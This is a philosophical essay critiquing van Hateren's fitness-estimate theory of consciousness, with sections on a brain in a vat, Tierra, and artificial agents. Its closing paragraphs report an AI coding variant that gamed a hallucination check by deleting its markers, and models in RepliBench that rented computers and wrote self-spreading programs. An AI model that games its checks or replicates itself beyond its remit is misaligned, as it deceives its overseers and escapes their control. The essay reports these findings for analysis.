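The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides explain such cases by arguing that organisms execute adaptations and do not maximise fitness. People evolved sexual desire and affection for children because these feelings used to lead to descendants. They still act on those feelings when contraception breaks that connection, and nothing in their minds needs to track overall fitness.

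This is a serious rival to van Hateren's view, because it explains human behaviour without X. Both could be right, since X might be one of the adaptations that people execute. But a person who knowingly uses reliable contraception has the information needed to lower x. If x estimates the person's chances of surviving and reproducing, their behaviour should become somewhat more variable in general. Vasectomy would be a better test than the pill, because it leaves sex hormones largely unchanged, although many men who have one already have all the children they want.

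Van Hateren could reply that X relies on rules of thumb, such as sexual and social success, and does not account for the effect of contraception. x would then summarize old cues, which is close to what Tooby and Cosmides describe. He could also appeal to extensive fitness, since people with fewer children may have more time to help others and spread their ideas. That would remove the mismatch, but it depends on the broad notion of fitness that makes the theory hard to test.

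### A brain in a vat

The philosopher Hilary Putnam made famous a thought experiment in which inner states are separated from the world more completely. A scientist removes a person's brain, keeps it alive in a vat and connects it to a computer. The computer sends the brain the signals it would normally receive and responds to the signals the brain sends out, so the person notices no change.

Van Hateren holds that the person's thoughts keep their aboutness at first, because most of X is in the brain and keeps estimating the world it assumes is there. A thought about the kitchen kettle is still about the kettle, even if the person now sees only a simulated one. He argues that the aboutness decays over time because it depends on x raising real fitness, and the brain has no body, no relatives in the simulated world and no physical community. The simulated people have no real fitness either,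 so their apparent thoughts are about nothing. The brain will soon discover this, become confused and eventually lose consciousness.

The first claim is plausible but hard to reconcile with the reason for the decay. Once the scientist controls everything, no change in the brain's behaviour can improve its survival. If aboutness requires x to have some prospect of raising real fitness, it should therefore end on the first day. If the structure of X is enough to preserve aboutness, it isn't clear why aboutness should fade later. Van Hateren could answer that x affects fitness slowly, so a short interruption doesn't matter. This would explain why a brain that will soon get its body back keeps its aboutness, but not why a brain that never will should keep it for a while.

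The brain also can't become confused unless its signals differ from those of ordinary life, and in a perfect simulation they wouldn't. Van Hateren therefore says that a perfect simulation is impossible, because simulated people would lack aboutness and couldn't keep up a meaningful dialogue. Chatbots already count against this prediction. On van Hateren's theory they have no aboutness, yet many people find long conversations with them meaningful. A lifelong simulated friendship would be much harder to sustain, but the theory doesn't show what would reveal that it was simulated.

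Van Hateren (2021), in *Solutions to some philosophical problems of consciousness*, considers a billion people who follow instructions that together simulate a brain. They don't survive or reproduce as a unit, so the simulated brain has no fitness for an estimate to match. A character in the scientist's program also has no fitness if the program merely calculates that the character has had a child.

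Some programs do copy themselves, however. In the early 1990s the biologist Thomas Ray created Tierra, a system in which short programs competed for memory and processor time. The first program had 80 instructions, and it gave rise to parasites of 45 instructions that used their neighbours' code to reproduce. Each copy occupied physical memory, and a program that failed to copy itself left no descendants. If fitness depends only on survival and reproduction, these programs had a simple fitness of their own. On van Hateren's account they lacked aboutness because they had no X, not because they ran inside a computer.

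Van Hateren also considers a person whose cells someone gradually replaces with silicon. The final version might be unable to reproduce or die, and would have no relatives to help, so it would have no real fitness to estimate. Most of this description also fits Lonesome George, the last known Pinta Island tortoise, who lived in captivity for about forty years and left no offspring. George could still die, which the silicon person perhaps could not. But it would be strange if being the last of his kind had gradually made his hunger less about food.

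### Artificial agents with assigned goals

Van Hateren imagines robots that mutate more when they move slowly. They have a goal chosen by engineers in place of x, and their inner measure of success has little to do with their survival or reproduction. That measure therefore lacks the kind of aboutness that x is supposed to have, although people could still interpret it.

If such agents reproduce, van Hateren expects selection to turn the goal into an estimate of fitness. This should happen faster in intelligent agents, because intelligence requires changing sub-goals often. The agents might then multiply and compete with people for resources, which he considers a compelling reason not to build them. Engineers might isolate the goal from change, but van Hateren doubts that the isolation could last, and it might stop the agents from developing shared symbols.

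The argument requires that the agents' own behaviour determines how often they are copied, that copies inherit differences in their goals, and that nothing protects those goals from change. The first condition mostly fails for today's commercial AI systems, because companies decide which models to train, copy and retire, but it may hold in the future. *RepliBench*, a 2025 study by the UK AI Security Institute, found that models could rent computers and write programs that spread themselves. They had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last, though models have become much more capable since then.

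The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) comes closer to the second condition. Its coding agents rewrite their own code, and the system keeps the variants that work and builds mainly on those that score well on programming tests. The underlying language model stays the same, and researchers choose the tests. Selection therefore favours high scores, even when they don't measure what the researchers intended. In one experiment, which rewarded agents for not inventing the results of tools they hadn't used, a variant got a perfect score by removing the markers that the check relied on. Selection in such a system favours whatever gets variants copied, and it would favour reproduction for its own sake only if people stopped deciding which variants to copy.
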